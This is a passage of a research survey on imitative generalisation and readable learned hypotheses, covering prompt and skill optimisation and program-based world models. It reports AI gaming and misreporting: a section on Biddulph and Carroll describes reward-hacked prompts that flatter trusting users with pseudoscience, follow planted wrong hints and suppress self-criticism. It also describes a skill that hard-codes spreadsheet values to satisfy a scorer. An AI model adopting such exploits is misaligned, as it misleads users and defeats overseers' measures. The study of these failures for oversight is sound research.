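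At the starting point of zero, every caption has an even chance of being a husky, so the gradient points along the sum of the husky vectors minus the sum of the others. This difference is (4.04, 2.12), or (0.89, 0.46) after scaling to length one, and the last column shows how well each caption matches it. Given the sorted list, a language model might produce the phrases "shows snow" and "shows a wolf-like dog". The snow phrase correlates better with the match (0.95 against 0.89) because the terrier falls in the middle of the list, but it predicts the labels less well. Only three of the four snowy captions describe huskies, so its log likelihood can't exceed −2.25 nats. The wolf-like dog phrase separates the classes perfectly, so its log likelihood can get arbitrarily close to zero, and the cycle adopts it.

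Without the terrier, both phrases would be true of the same captions and would tie. The algorithm has no prior term to break the tie, which is the situation in Barnes's husky example.

Zhong and colleagues tested the algorithm on data with known descriptions. For clustering, they took 2,048 texts from each of five collections with between 4 and 21 topics. For classification, they used 5,000 newspaper articles in 20 classes, each defined by a topic, a place and a language. For time series, they used sequences of 2,048 articles in which some or all of these properties varied over time. The F1 scores below measure how closely the texts picked out by the phrases match those picked out by the true descriptions.

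| Method | Clustering | Time series | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a language model for phrases directly | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Fit vectors and write phrases once | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.58 |
| Refine with randomly chosen suggestions | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| Full algorithm | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

The full algorithm did nearly as well as K-means, a standard clustering method that scored 0.65 but gives no descriptions. So on these data, using readable phrases lowered the score only slightly. The gradient also helped, as the third row shows.

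But newspaper readers already have words for these topics, and the text vectors already encode them. When Zhong and colleagues used vectors that carried no information about which texts were similar, the clustering score fell to 0.50. If a protein network had learned something that no language model could recognise in a sorted list, this method would not find a phrase for it. The method is also slow, because a language model has to check every candidate phrase against every text. One run checked about 100 candidates against about 1,000 conversations, which took roughly 100,000 calls. With the same number of candidates, a billion examples would take 100 billion calls.

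### Translating learned vectors

If soft prompts are easy to find, another option is to train a model to translate them into text. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained soft prompts for thousands of tasks, then trained a copy of the same 8-billion-weight model to turn each one into a description of its task. On new classification tasks, the translations included 80% of the correct labels. For a task about drums, pianos, violins, flutes and guitars, the translator listed all five, along with harp, cello and banjo. But when the model was given the translations instead of the soft prompts, it retained on average only 32% of the soft prompts' performance.

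The translator's training is a problem for imitative generalisation even if that figure improves. Nobody knows the true meaning of a soft prompt, so Kongsomjit and colleagues used the official task description as the correct translation, though they acknowledge it may be incomplete. Suppose training produces a soft prompt that makes the model identify huskies by the snow. "Name the breed of the dog" would count as a perfect translation, but it omits the reliance on snow, which the overseers need to know about.

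Overseers could ask an activation oracle about snow directly. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about vectors taken from inside another model. Their answers are hard to rely on. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the vectors from whether the oracle can put it into words, and describes blind spots for particular concepts in fine-tuned oracles. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, found that an oracle's stated confidence carried no useful signal. Agreement among twenty sampled answers was a better guide when the oracle had to give free-form answers, but agreement can't reveal a blind spot that affects all twenty.

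### Whether a human prior would repair readability

Two experiments that use a language model as the prior show different ways the prior term in imitative generalisation can fail as a remedy for unreadable text. The term seems a natural remedy because no sensible person would give a high prior to a string of fragments.

Patel and colleagues trained a network to write prompts for classifying film reviews. They also rewarded it for text that GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of the model using the prompts, could easily predict. Without that reward, the best five-token prompt was "Role Owner Media Widget profoundly", with 81% accuracy. With a small weight on predictability, accuracy fell to 71% and the prompt became "Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely". When predictability was the only goal, the network wrote "Options Info Info Info" and kept repeating "Info". GPT-2 XL, the learned prior, scored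 this text highly because repetition is easy to predict, but a person would not.

In the second experiment, the prior scored text correctly, but the gradient-based search failed to find text with a high prior probability. *BayesPrompt* (Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions that would lead a 1-billion-weight model to a given answer. Its score has the same form as the one in imitative generalisation, and adds the log probability of the question under a language model to the log probability of the answer. Gradient-based searches that started from random tokens still ended at text with very low probability under that prior. Nando Tezoh and colleagues then tried random sampling, starting from a fluent draft written by a model trained to work backwards from answers to questions. The sampler proposed replacing, inserting or deleting tokens, and accepted or rejected each change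 by a rule that favours higher-scoring text but sometimes accepts lower-scoring text. The resulting questions were nearly as fluent as real ones and led to the answer with only slightly less confidence.

This is some evidence on the question that the waywardness experiment left open, since readable text performed nearly as well as real questions. But each question had to account for only one answer, and the model had already been trained on similar pairs. A language model's prior also measures fluency, so a false hypothesis such as "A husky is any dog standing on snow" can score well because it is fluent.

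Fluency also matters less as the data grow, just as disbelief in the snow rule did. A random sequence of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has a log probability of about −216 nats. If a fluent sentence of the same length scores −60, a random sequence with the same slight advantage per photograph would match its total score after about 15,000 photographs.

Nonsense could never gain that advantage with a human reader, who would have to guess if given it as instructions. The true human likelihood therefore protects z from nonsense more strongly than the prior does. But the search uses a model's imitation of the human likelihood, and nonsense can steer language models. The model has to learn that a person would get nothing from text that is informative to the model itself.

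Barnes's retraining step would correct the imitations once the search produced nonsense, but the search would then find other text that they still overrate. Suppose the errors in the imitated prior are random, with a standard deviation of 5 nats. A search that compares a million equally plausible hypotheses and keeps the highest-rated one will typically choose one overrated by about 24 nats, which is more than the 15 nats separating the two husky entries. A gradient makes such errors easier to find, and nobody has measured how many rounds of human judgement it would take to remove them. People might not notice if the final z\* were less believable than the imitation had predicted, though they would notice if it were gibberish.

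Considering only text that a language model would plausibly write can reduce the risk, since the imitations are likely to be more accurate on such text. *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) attributes the shift towards searching directly in natural language partly to learned vectors being unreadable. Some of these methods use revisions suggested by a language model, known as "textual gradients". Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* that these revisions often help for reasons the gradient analogy doesn't explain.

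## Text rewritten by a language model

Christiano and Barnes both suggested guiding the search over text with a model that imitates how people come up with hypotheses. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes gives the example of labellers who write down what they think each breed of dog looks like. The search no longer needs a specially trained model, because language models have already learned from enormous amounts of human writing. A language model can often suggest a sensible revision when given a draft and a record of the mistakes it led to.

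### Reflecting on failures

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, built a search algorithm on this ability. GEPA improves the prompts of a system that makes one or more calls to a language model, and it leaves the model's weights alone. It splits the labelled examples into a set to learn from and a set for comparing prompts, and starts with a pool that contains one simple prompt. It then repeats four steps:

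1. It picks a prompt from the pool.
2. It runs the system on a few of the learning examples and records the model's reasoning, its use of tools, its answers and their scores. If the scoring program produces any text, such as an error message, GEPA records that too.
3. It shows the prompt and the record to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new version.
4. It runs the new version on the same examples. If the score has improved, the new prompt joins the pool, and GEPA scores it on the whole comparison set.

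When the budget of runs is spent, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average on the comparison set.

GEPA's rule for picking which prompt to revise keeps the pool varied. It considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one example, unless another prompt does at least as well on all the examples and better on some. Suppose prompt A gives correct answers on five of nine comparison photographs and prompt B on the other four. GEPA would pick A with probability 5/9 and B with probability 4/9, and would ignore a prompt that succeeded on only three of A's five photographs. A search that always revised the best prompt would abandon B, even though B contains knowledge that A lacks. Over four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best prompt.

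Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. Reinforcement learning used 24,000 runs on each task.

| Task | Starting score | Reinforcement learning | GEPA | Runs in GEPA's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
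| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| Delegating work without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Mixed mathematics (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA used most of its runs to compare prompts, and needed only 79 to 737 runs on the learning examples to reach its best results. Scores alone show only that an answer was wrong, while GEPA's rewriting model can identify which document the system failed to look for. GEPA can therefore use the data to come up with changes as well as to test them, which the score-only searches over weights could not do.

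Reinforcement learning is again an easier baseline to beat than the ordinary training that imitative generalisation has to match, but it still scored higher on competition mathematics. This could be because some skills are hard to put into instructions, although the AIME test has only 30 problems, so the six-point gap is about two problems.

The resulting prompts are ordinary English. One of them explains how to write a second search query after the first has found part of the answer. It recommends looking for connected facts that are still missing instead of rewording the question. For example, if the documents found so far give the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the query should be about the population of the Madeira archipelago in 2011. The prompts also work in other models. Those written for Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini from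 53.0 to 62.0, compared with 65.2 for prompts that GEPA developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. But transfer alone is weak evidence that people would understand a text the way models do, since the mostly unreadable prompts from PEZ also worked in other models.

### Large gains from short documents

*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to skills, which are documents of instructions given to an agent before it starts a task. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in several steps. SkillOpt runs the agent on a batch of tasks, usually 40. A second model reviews the successes and failures in groups of eight and proposes additions, deletions and replacements. SkillOpt applies only the most promising edits, at most four by default, and keeps the revised document only if the agent does strictly better with it on a separate set of tasks. It stores rejected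 edits so that the second model can avoid repeating them.

With GPT-5.5 in both roles, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8% without a skill to 82.3%. GEPA's prompts averaged 73.4% on the same benchmarks, and documents written by human experts averaged 73.7%. Yang and colleagues tested 52 combinations of model, benchmark and software, and SkillOpt came first or tied for first in all of them. The gains are probably a little overstated, because the main results on three benchmarks equal the highest scores in comparisons of edit limits and schedules. The default settings gave 87.1%, 77.5% and 61.3% on these benchmarks, instead of 87.3%, 80.7% and 66.9%. These lower scores are still well above GEPA's 84.8%, 73.6% and 43.2%, except on the first benchmark, where the gap is small.

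The final documents were 379 to 1,995 tokens long after one to four accepted edits. The longest is about 1,500 words and takes six minutes to read. On a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, accuracy reached 66.9% after a single accepted edit, compared with 37.6% without a skill.

The 379-token document is too short to teach much mathematics. One of its rules is to rank the options by how strong a theorem each one states, and to prefer a stronger statement the agent can justify over a true but weaker one. GPT-5.5 already knew enough to judge the theorems and needed to know what kind of answer the benchmark rewards. A test with less data supports this reading. When SkillOpt learned from one example, accuracy on this benchmark was 59.1%, compared with 70.5% when it learned from the full training set.

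Much of what a network learns would be harder to acquire this way because it consists of many small regularities. Suppose a reader labels 95% of photographs correctly and a new sentence in z raises this to 96%. Distinguishing that improvement from chance by two standard errors takes about 1,900 test photographs. An improvement of a hundredth of a percentage point takes about 19 million. Testing each sentence only on the photographs it concerns would reduce these numbers, but a language model that looks at eight failures at a time is unlikely to propose a sentence with so small an effect. Gradient descent can accumulate many tiny improvements without testing each one separately. *SkillOpt-Lite* (2026) classes skill optimisation as zeroth-order, meaning that it learns about the score only by trying out texts. The language model's proposals are much better informed than random changes to weights,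 but the search still has to test them one version at a time.

SkillOpt's documents also contain lessons about how the tasks are scored. In the spreadsheet benchmark, the scoring program reads the values in the cells, so the agent learned to calculate the results itself and enter them as fixed numbers, even when the task mentioned a formula. This raises the score but is worse for a user who wants the sheet to update when the data change. Anyone who reads the document can at least find this rule and remove it.

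### Exploits written in plain English

Biddulph and Carroll studied this advantage in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*. Reinforcement learning often teaches a model to exploit flaws in its reward (reward hacking) and stores the strategy in the weights. Overseers can look for signs of it in the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but a model may not need to reason about a simple exploit. GEPA, in contrast, leaves the weights unchanged, so any change it makes to the model's behaviour has to come from the prompt.

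Biddulph and Carroll built three environments with deliberately flawed rewards:

- **Hinted questions.** Half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The model earned reward for following the hint when there was one and for answering correctly otherwise.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations showed that some of them had followed AI advice without question and that others had checked it. The reward favoured agreeing with the trusting users, including those with delusions, and correcting the sceptical ones.
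- **Word chains.** The model built chains such as ROCK, ROLL, DICE, in which each neighbouring pair comes from a common phrase, and then criticised its own work. Another language model read the criticism before grading the chain, so admitting a weak link could cost reward.

They compared prompted models with models trained by reinforcement learning across a range of hacking rates. They checked whether the prompts described the exploit and whether the trained models' written reasoning mentioned it. A large majority of the prompts that caused frequent hacking described the exploit. Trained models with similar hacking rates mentioned it less consistently in all three environments.

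The difference was clearest for sycophancy. One prompt contained instructions to look through the notes and classify the user as "The Skeptic", who might consult doctors and lawyers, or "The Believer", who might act on advice without review. The model then had to debunk a sceptic's suspicions or confirm a believer's by talking about hidden technology. Models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe the user's idea, and very rarely wrote that their answer depended on how trusting the user was.

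The choice of environments favoured the prompts. Biddulph and Carroll picked exploits that a model can carry out without reasoning about them, because overseers are most likely to miss these. An exploit that requires several steps of planning would probably appear more often in a trained model's reasoning.

The exploit was readable, so it could also be removed. A language model deleted the passages that described unwanted behaviour and left the rest. This generally lowered the flawed reward, made hacking less frequent, and improved performance on the measure the designers cared about. In the sycophancy prompt, for example, the model removed the classification of users but kept the advice to cite evidence and suggest therapy. Biddulph and Carroll also developed a method that removes instructions that contribute nothing to the reward, so a reader has less to check.

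Deletion did not always remove the whole exploit. In a few cases, the remaining text included harmless-looking phrases that still encouraged it. On multiple-choice questions where the hint was a fake grading script, describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy the script's answer more often, although nothing in the phrase recommends doing so. In the sycophancy environment, telling the model to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID" tended to make it confirm users' beliefs with pseudoscience. Even so, hacking was less frequent than with the full prompt. A careful human reader might notice that such phrases are odd, but would have trouble predicting their effect.

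In two of the three environments, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. GEPA makes a few large changes to a text, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights, and some strategies may be hard to describe in words. Biddulph and Carroll narrowed the gap by first training a teacher model with reinforcement learning and then giving GEPA examples of the teacher's responses. This helped even when they left out the teacher's reasoning, so the method may work with a teacher whose reasoning nobody can follow.

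A teacher could serve the same purpose in imitative generalisation. Developers could train an ordinary network on D as the teacher, and a language model could study its answers and write down, as z, what the network seems to have learned. Any difference in performance between the network and a reader with that text would measure the knowledge still missing from z, but would not identify it. If the teacher had learned the snow rule, its answers would pass that rule on along with everything else.

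### What the reader already knows

Both GEPA and imitative generalisation look for a text that lets a reader do well on labelled data, and people can inspect that text. The reader in GEPA and SkillOpt is a pretrained model that answers as well as it can, using anything in its weights, whereas in imitative generalisation it is a person or a model imitating one.

Suppose that adding the husky entry lowers the log prior of z by 30 nats. A person who has never heard of huskies and has to guess among 100 breeds gives the right label a probability of 0.01. If the entry raises this to 0.95, it gains about 4.6 nats per photograph of a husky, so seven photographs are enough to justify including it. If the reader is instead a pretrained model that already gives the right label a probability of 0.95, the entry gains nothing, no matter how many photographs D contains, and the search leaves it out.

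The best text for this reader might be just "Name the breed of the dog". It is short and entirely believable, but the model reading it may recognise huskies by the snow. Barnes's precaution of not training the likelihood model on the labels in D is not enough to prevent this, because a pretrained model may have learned the snow rule from captioned photographs before the search for z began.

Biddulph and Carroll encountered this kind of problem in an early version of the word-chain environment. The instructions asked the model to judge each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but it often wrote no criticism, even before GEPA had changed anything. Since the model already behaved as the reward favoured, an optimised prompt would not have had to mention this behaviour. They had to change the instructions to ask for as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. An optimised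 prompt can therefore describe only the behaviour it adds, and overseers who want to know everything the model does still have to examine its weights or test it.

A pretrained reader may also respond to text in ways that no person would. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's score so that it searched for additions to a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The prompt had to keep all the information needed for the task and not contradict it. GEPA added remarks about honey never spoiling, the length of the Nile and dolphins sleeping with one eye open. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer. People would consider the remarks irrelevant but have little reason to doubt them, so checking whether the text is true would not expose the problem.

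Replacing the pretrained reader with an accurate imitation of a human reader would deal with both difficulties. The imitation would ignore the dolphins, and it would not recognise a husky until z explained what one looks like. Trainers would have to build it through Barnes's loop of human judgements and retraining. The short documents would then be too short, because a person given SkillOpt's 379 tokens on mathematics would still be unable to judge the theorems. z would also have to contain at least the mathematics the person doesn't know. The gains from prompt optimisation are therefore little evidence that a short text could replace a network's weights.

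### Adding a human prior

The score that these methods maximise has no term for how believable the text is. In *GraphSkillEvo* (2026), which also optimises skills, the objective for a skill s is simply its average score r on the examples x in a dataset D:

J(s) = (1/|D|) Σ r(x, s).

*Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) describes several other skill optimisers, all of which learn from task outcomes. Some prompt optimisers also penalise length or the cost of running the model. A length penalty is a kind of prior, but it does not track plausibility.

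In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, people's disapproval of a strategy has an effect only after the search ends. If the search has used its whole budget refining an exploit, deleting the exploit can't recover the better strategies the search might have found. Including a prior in the score would steer the search away from texts that describe such exploits from the start. For documents as short as SkillOpt's, people could supply the prior themselves by reading every version that passed the test on new tasks and comparing it with the previous one. With one to four accepted edits per document, this would take less than half an hour. The likelihood would still require a model to imitate people.

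Putting a prior inside the score would also create a risk that GEPA's prompts hide exploits. The current score doesn't reward hiding an exploit, and describing it plainly is the easiest way to make the model carry it out. If the score penalised plain descriptions, the search would favour texts that produce the same behaviour but look harmless to the judge. The phrases about a logic engine and quantum jargon show that such texts exist, and the experiment with trivia shows that GEPA can find harmless-looking text with a large effect. Biddulph and Carroll don't expect GEPA to write illegible prompts unless someone trains the rewriting model to do so, but a legible text can still have an effect that nobody would guess.

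An accurate human reader would remove most of this danger, as it would for nonsense text, so training needs to use the human prior and the human likelihood together. Adding only the prior, with a pretrained model still as the reader, could make the prompts less informative than they are now.

### Memory in text or in weights

Systems that keep learning after release face a similar choice of representation, since they can store new lessons as text or change their weights. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, already uses text. When a conversation gets too long, it writes a summary to continue from, and it can consult written skills when a task calls for them. Anyone can read these texts to see what the agent has recorded. Biddulph calls methods that store what they learn in a readable form "legible learning", a term that would also cover improvements to the programs that call a model.

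A developer can also correct a single sentence of text, and a new model can read an old model's notes, whereas it may be unable to use the old model's stored vectors. Yang and colleagues found that the benefit of a written skill transfers better to some models than to others. A spreadsheet skill learned with GPT-5.4 improved the score of a smaller version, GPT-5.4-mini, by 9.4 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for a skill learned with GPT-5.4-mini itself. For the smallest version, GPT-5.4-nano, the gains were 3.0 and 19.0 points. Skills transferred much better between programs when the model stayed the same. GPT-5.5 solved 22.1% of the spreadsheet tasks in Claude Code without a skill and 81.8% with one learned in Codex, a similar program made by OpenAI.

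Weights can absorb much more than a model can read before each task, and they don't lengthen its input. Yang and colleagues suggest eventually training models to behave the same without a skill as with it, which they see as a step towards adapting the weights. This would save computation, but the text would then only be a record of what the developers meant the model to learn. On questions unlike those in the training, the network's own prior would again determine how the lesson generalised. A developer who mainly wants to save computation can instead store the results of the model's initial processing of the text and reuse them for every task. This avoids most of the repeated computation, and the model still works from words that people can read and change.

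## Programs as models of the world

GEPA's remarks about dolphins did harm because of the way GPT-5 Mini responds to text. A Python interpreter ignores such remarks and runs the rest of a program the same way every time. So if z is a program that takes a question and returns a probability for each answer, a search can calculate P(y | x, z) by running it. A person who took the program as true would give the same probabilities. No model has to imitate the human likelihood, so the search has no imitation errors to exploit. People still have to supply Prior(z), which requires understanding the code.

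Most of the relevant experiments are about world models, which predict how an environment changes after an action. In these experiments, D is a record of situations, actions and outcomes. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that if a language model only writes the program, people can inspect, replay and verify that program without the model.

### Repairing a single program

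In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a Python function that takes a list of objects and an action and returns the new list. If the function got any recorded outcome wrong, GPT-4 was given the failures and revised the code. WorldCoder kept every version and chose randomly which one to repair next, favouring versions that explained more of the record and had fewer failed repairs. It could therefore try a version that explained 50% of the record, which might be easier to fix, even when another explained 60%.

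In AlfWorld, a simulated household, the agent built up a program of more than 250 lines, with rules such as that it can't take things out of a closed cupboard. It typically needed about 20 exploratory steps to get its first reward. For comparison, reinforcement learning with neural networks took over a million steps to learn Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with just two boxes.

Many programs can fit a short record, and Tang and colleagues chose among them by requiring that the goal be reachable under the program. This suits exploration, because the agent then tests the program's optimistic predictions and soon finds out which are false. It would be a poor substitute for a human prior on D′, where nobody can check whether a convenient hypothesis is true.

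WorldCoder also assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the agent sees everything relevant. A program that returns a single outcome gives every other outcome a probability of zero, so one wrong prediction in a billion examples would make its log likelihood minus infinity.

### Many small programs with fitted weights

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, replaced the single program with hundreds of small ones, each of which predicts one aspect of what happens next. A typical program sets the player's vertical velocity to −6 if the action is FIRE and the player is standing on a platform. The combined prediction is a weighted product:

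p(o′ | h) = (1/Z) Π pᵢ(o′ | h)^θᵢ

Here h is the history of observations and actions, o′ is the next observation, pᵢ is the prediction of program i, and θᵢ is its weight. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is easy to compute because PoE-World treats each attribute of each object separately, and each attribute has a limited number of possible values.

Learning takes four steps, which repeat as new data arrive:

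1. GPT-4o reads a short stretch of play as text, lists possible causes for each change, and turns each cause into a Python function.
2. PoE-World converts the functions into probabilities. A function that sets a velocity puts most of the probability on that value and a little on the others. If its condition doesn't hold, all values are equally probable.
3. A gradient-based method finds the weights that make the recorded observations most probable, with a penalty on large weights.
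4. PoE-World deletes every program whose weight is below 0.01.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player's horizontal velocity can be −2, 0 or +2. One program predicts −2 when the player presses LEFT, and another predicts 0 when the player touches a wall. Each program gives the value it predicts a probability of 0.8 and each of the other two 0.1. The player presses LEFT against a wall and stays still. With both weights at 1, the products for −2, 0 and +2 are 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, so the model gives moving left and standing still a 47% chance each.

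The gradient of the log probability with respect to θᵢ is log pᵢ for the outcome that occurred, minus the average of log pᵢ under the combined prediction. Here the gradient is +1.10 for the wall program and −0.98 for the LEFT program. Changing each θᵢ by half its gradient gives the second row below.

| Weights (LEFT, wall) | −2 at wall | 0 at wall | +2 at wall | −2 on open floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
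| 1, 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| 0.51, 1.55 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| 1, 2 | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.80 |

The step fixes the prediction at the wall, but it also makes the LEFT program's correct predictions on open floor less confident. Training on frames from open floor raises its weight again, and weights of 1 and 2 work well in both places without anyone having to write a rule that walls take precedence over LEFT.

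Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games. In Pong, the score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, the score stays at zero until the player collects a key. They also built a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents, and a version of Montezuma's Revenge with a new layout. For each original game, PoE-World and WorldCoder learned from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, followed by at most 3,000 steps of their own. The demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge never reached the key. PPO, in the table below, is a standard reinforcement learning method for neural networks.

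| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.00 | −20.67 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

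PoE-World still lost badly at Pong, but PPO needed over a million steps to overtake it. PPO's network started with no knowledge, while GPT-4o had already learned what ladders and keys are for. The scores of 100 also slightly overstate the method's performance, because the planner had three tries with each world model. Only five of nine tries succeeded in Montezuma's Revenge, and four of nine in the variant.

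On frames from random play in Montezuma's Revenge, the world model predicted the whole next observation correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder. Piriyakulkij and colleagues added constraints that rule out impossible scenes, such as a player hanging beside a rope instead of on it. Without these constraints, only two of nine tries succeeded, although next-step accuracy hardly changed. A likelihood that scores one step at a time can therefore miss errors that ruin a long plan.

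This division of labour partly satisfies two of the demands on z at once. The programs are short and people can read them, and the gradient combines evidence from every frame to set their weights, as in the earlier method that fitted weights to short phrases. But the gradient can only adjust the weights of programs that GPT-4o has already written, so it cannot capture a regularity that none of them expresses.

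Each run of the search cost $20 in language model calls and took about eight hours. If the cost grew in proportion to the data, a billion frames would cost around $20 million. It could grow more slowly, since the search needs no new programs for frames that existing ones already predict, but nobody has tried anything close to that size.

### Results from 2026

Piriyakulkij and colleagues considered it intractable to write one large program even for an Atari game, but Dong, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did so in *Mind-Studio*. They gave a language model the most informative moments of play and asked it for a complete simulator. To test it, they started the simulator and the real game from the same state and held one action for eight frames. A prediction counted as correct only if the player ended on exactly the same pixel in both. For the actions chosen during play of Montezuma's Revenge, the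 single program was right 48.7% of the time and PoE-World 0.3%.

The comparison was not entirely fair to PoE-World. Mind-Studio received a file describing the map, the objects and the legal actions, and PoE-World ran without its own planner, which was too slow for the test. PoE-World also did better on random play in another game, Alien. Still, the result is good evidence that a single program can work in a game of this complexity.

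Programs have also worked in games that the language model is unlikely to know. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, tested an agent on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles without instructions. The agent keeps a Python model of the game, checks it against everything it has observed, and plans with it. While carrying out a plan, it compares each predicted screen with the real one and stops at the first difference. With GPT-5.5, it completed 15 games and averaged 58.12% on a score that measures efficiency relative to humans.

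Rodionov also prompts the agent repeatedly to replace special cases with general rules, which should make the code easier to read and more likely to work on later levels. The results varied a lot between runs, and he had no access to the private games. Frontier systems had scored below 1% in March 2026, but newer models have improved greatly on the benchmark, so the programs can't account for the whole difference.

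The best evidence from outside games comes from science, where the program is often a law with a few unknown constants. *Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) uses a language model only to propose forms for the law, and fits the constants with numerical methods. The agent keeps a pool of laws, each with a probability, which is closer to the distribution over hypotheses that Barnes had in mind than a single best z is. It scores each law by averaging its fit over the plausible values of its constants, which penalises laws flexible enough to fit almost anything. It then runs the experiment for which the laws' predictions differ most. In the husky example, this would mean asking for a photograph of a husky on grass.

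In one benchmark, the task is to predict the rate of a simulated enzyme reaction from seven quantities, including temperature and acidity. Murphy shows three of the laws the agent found after 15 experiments. In the table, E is the amount of enzyme, C is the concentration of the substance it acts on, and the other letters are constants. An error above 0.05 counts as a failure.

| True law | Law found | Error |
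|---|---|---|
| kEC / (K + C) | the same | 0.002 |
| the first law with an inhibitor and a temperature effect | the true law times three unnecessary factors | 0.033 |
| kECᵅ | kECⁿ / (Kⁿ + Cⁿ) | 0.115 |

For the second reaction, a competing method found a formula that multiplies powers of six of the seven quantities, including temperature to the power 25.8, and its error was 0.750. The true law contains an exponential function of temperature, and near 310 kelvin a power of 25.8 grows about as fast as that function would with a constant of 8,000. At 350 kelvin, the two would differ by about a fifth. A chemist would know which formula to trust at untested temperatures, and imitative generalisation tries to use this judgement. Murphy's agent doesn't use it, and by default assigns all the proposed forms equal probability before seeing data. On the third reaction, the competing method's formula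 had an error of only 0.018 and beat the agent's law.

### Reading the code

Short simulators are about as readable as a hypothesis can be. *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) prints three programs that a language model wrote to simulate a decaying oscillation. Each is about a dozen lines long, and they differ mainly in whether the oscillation decays exponentially, along a bell curve or as a power of time. A physicist could find that difference in seconds and say which kind of decay is most likely for a pendulum in air.

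PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. At 300 lines an hour, a careful reader would need over 13 hours to read it. WorldCoder's model of the same game had fewer than 100 lines, but it wrongly allowed the player to fly. The extra code in PoE-World's model captures real knowledge of the game, including how platforms and ladders restrict movement.

Reading every line would still not be enough, because each program's effect depends on the others. Three hundred programs form 44,850 pairs, any of which might conflict in some situation. The weights are also hard to interpret. If GPT-4o writes the same rule twice, the two copies can share one weight in any proportion, so a low weight may mean that a rule is redundant rather than doubtful.

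Shared weights can also hide a version of the snow rule. In one example that Piriyakulkij and colleagues give GPT-4o, a player starts to climb while touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, and each is among the suggested causes. If the two always appear together in D, the data can't distinguish the two rules, and each might get a weight of 0.5. With the probabilities from the LEFT example, the model would then assign a 59% chance of climbing to a player who touches the object without a ladder. Anyone who read the rule about the unidentified object would distrust it, and could delete it and refit the weights. This is an advantage over a neural network, but someone has to notice one rule among hundreds.

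Readers may rely on help from language models, but a study of explanations for much smaller programs gives some reason for caution. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. With eight possible faults, a four-four split yields one bit of information, while a one-seven split yields 0.54. A search over logical rules had learned the strategy from five training episodes. The researchers' system, LENS, had several language models describe the rules in plain English and combine their descriptions.

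Ai and colleagues recruited 100 people online and excluded 17 for taking too long. Of the remaining 83 people, 58 trained with the explanations and extra visual hints, and 25 trained without them. Everyone then chose the first test in 15 problems, five each on circuits, blocked water pipes and searches through ordered lists. The explanations made no significant difference on any of the three kinds of problem (p = 0.13, 0.47 and 0.15).

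Both groups chose much better tests than they would have by guessing at random. Ai and colleagues conclude that the problems may have been too easy to need explaining, or that the long explanations may have overloaded people. With only 25 people in the control group, the study could also have missed a modest benefit. Ai and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations of learned programs did help. Their own experiment measured whether people could apply a strategy, not whether they could tell a plausible program from an implausible one, so it provides little evidence about Prior(z).

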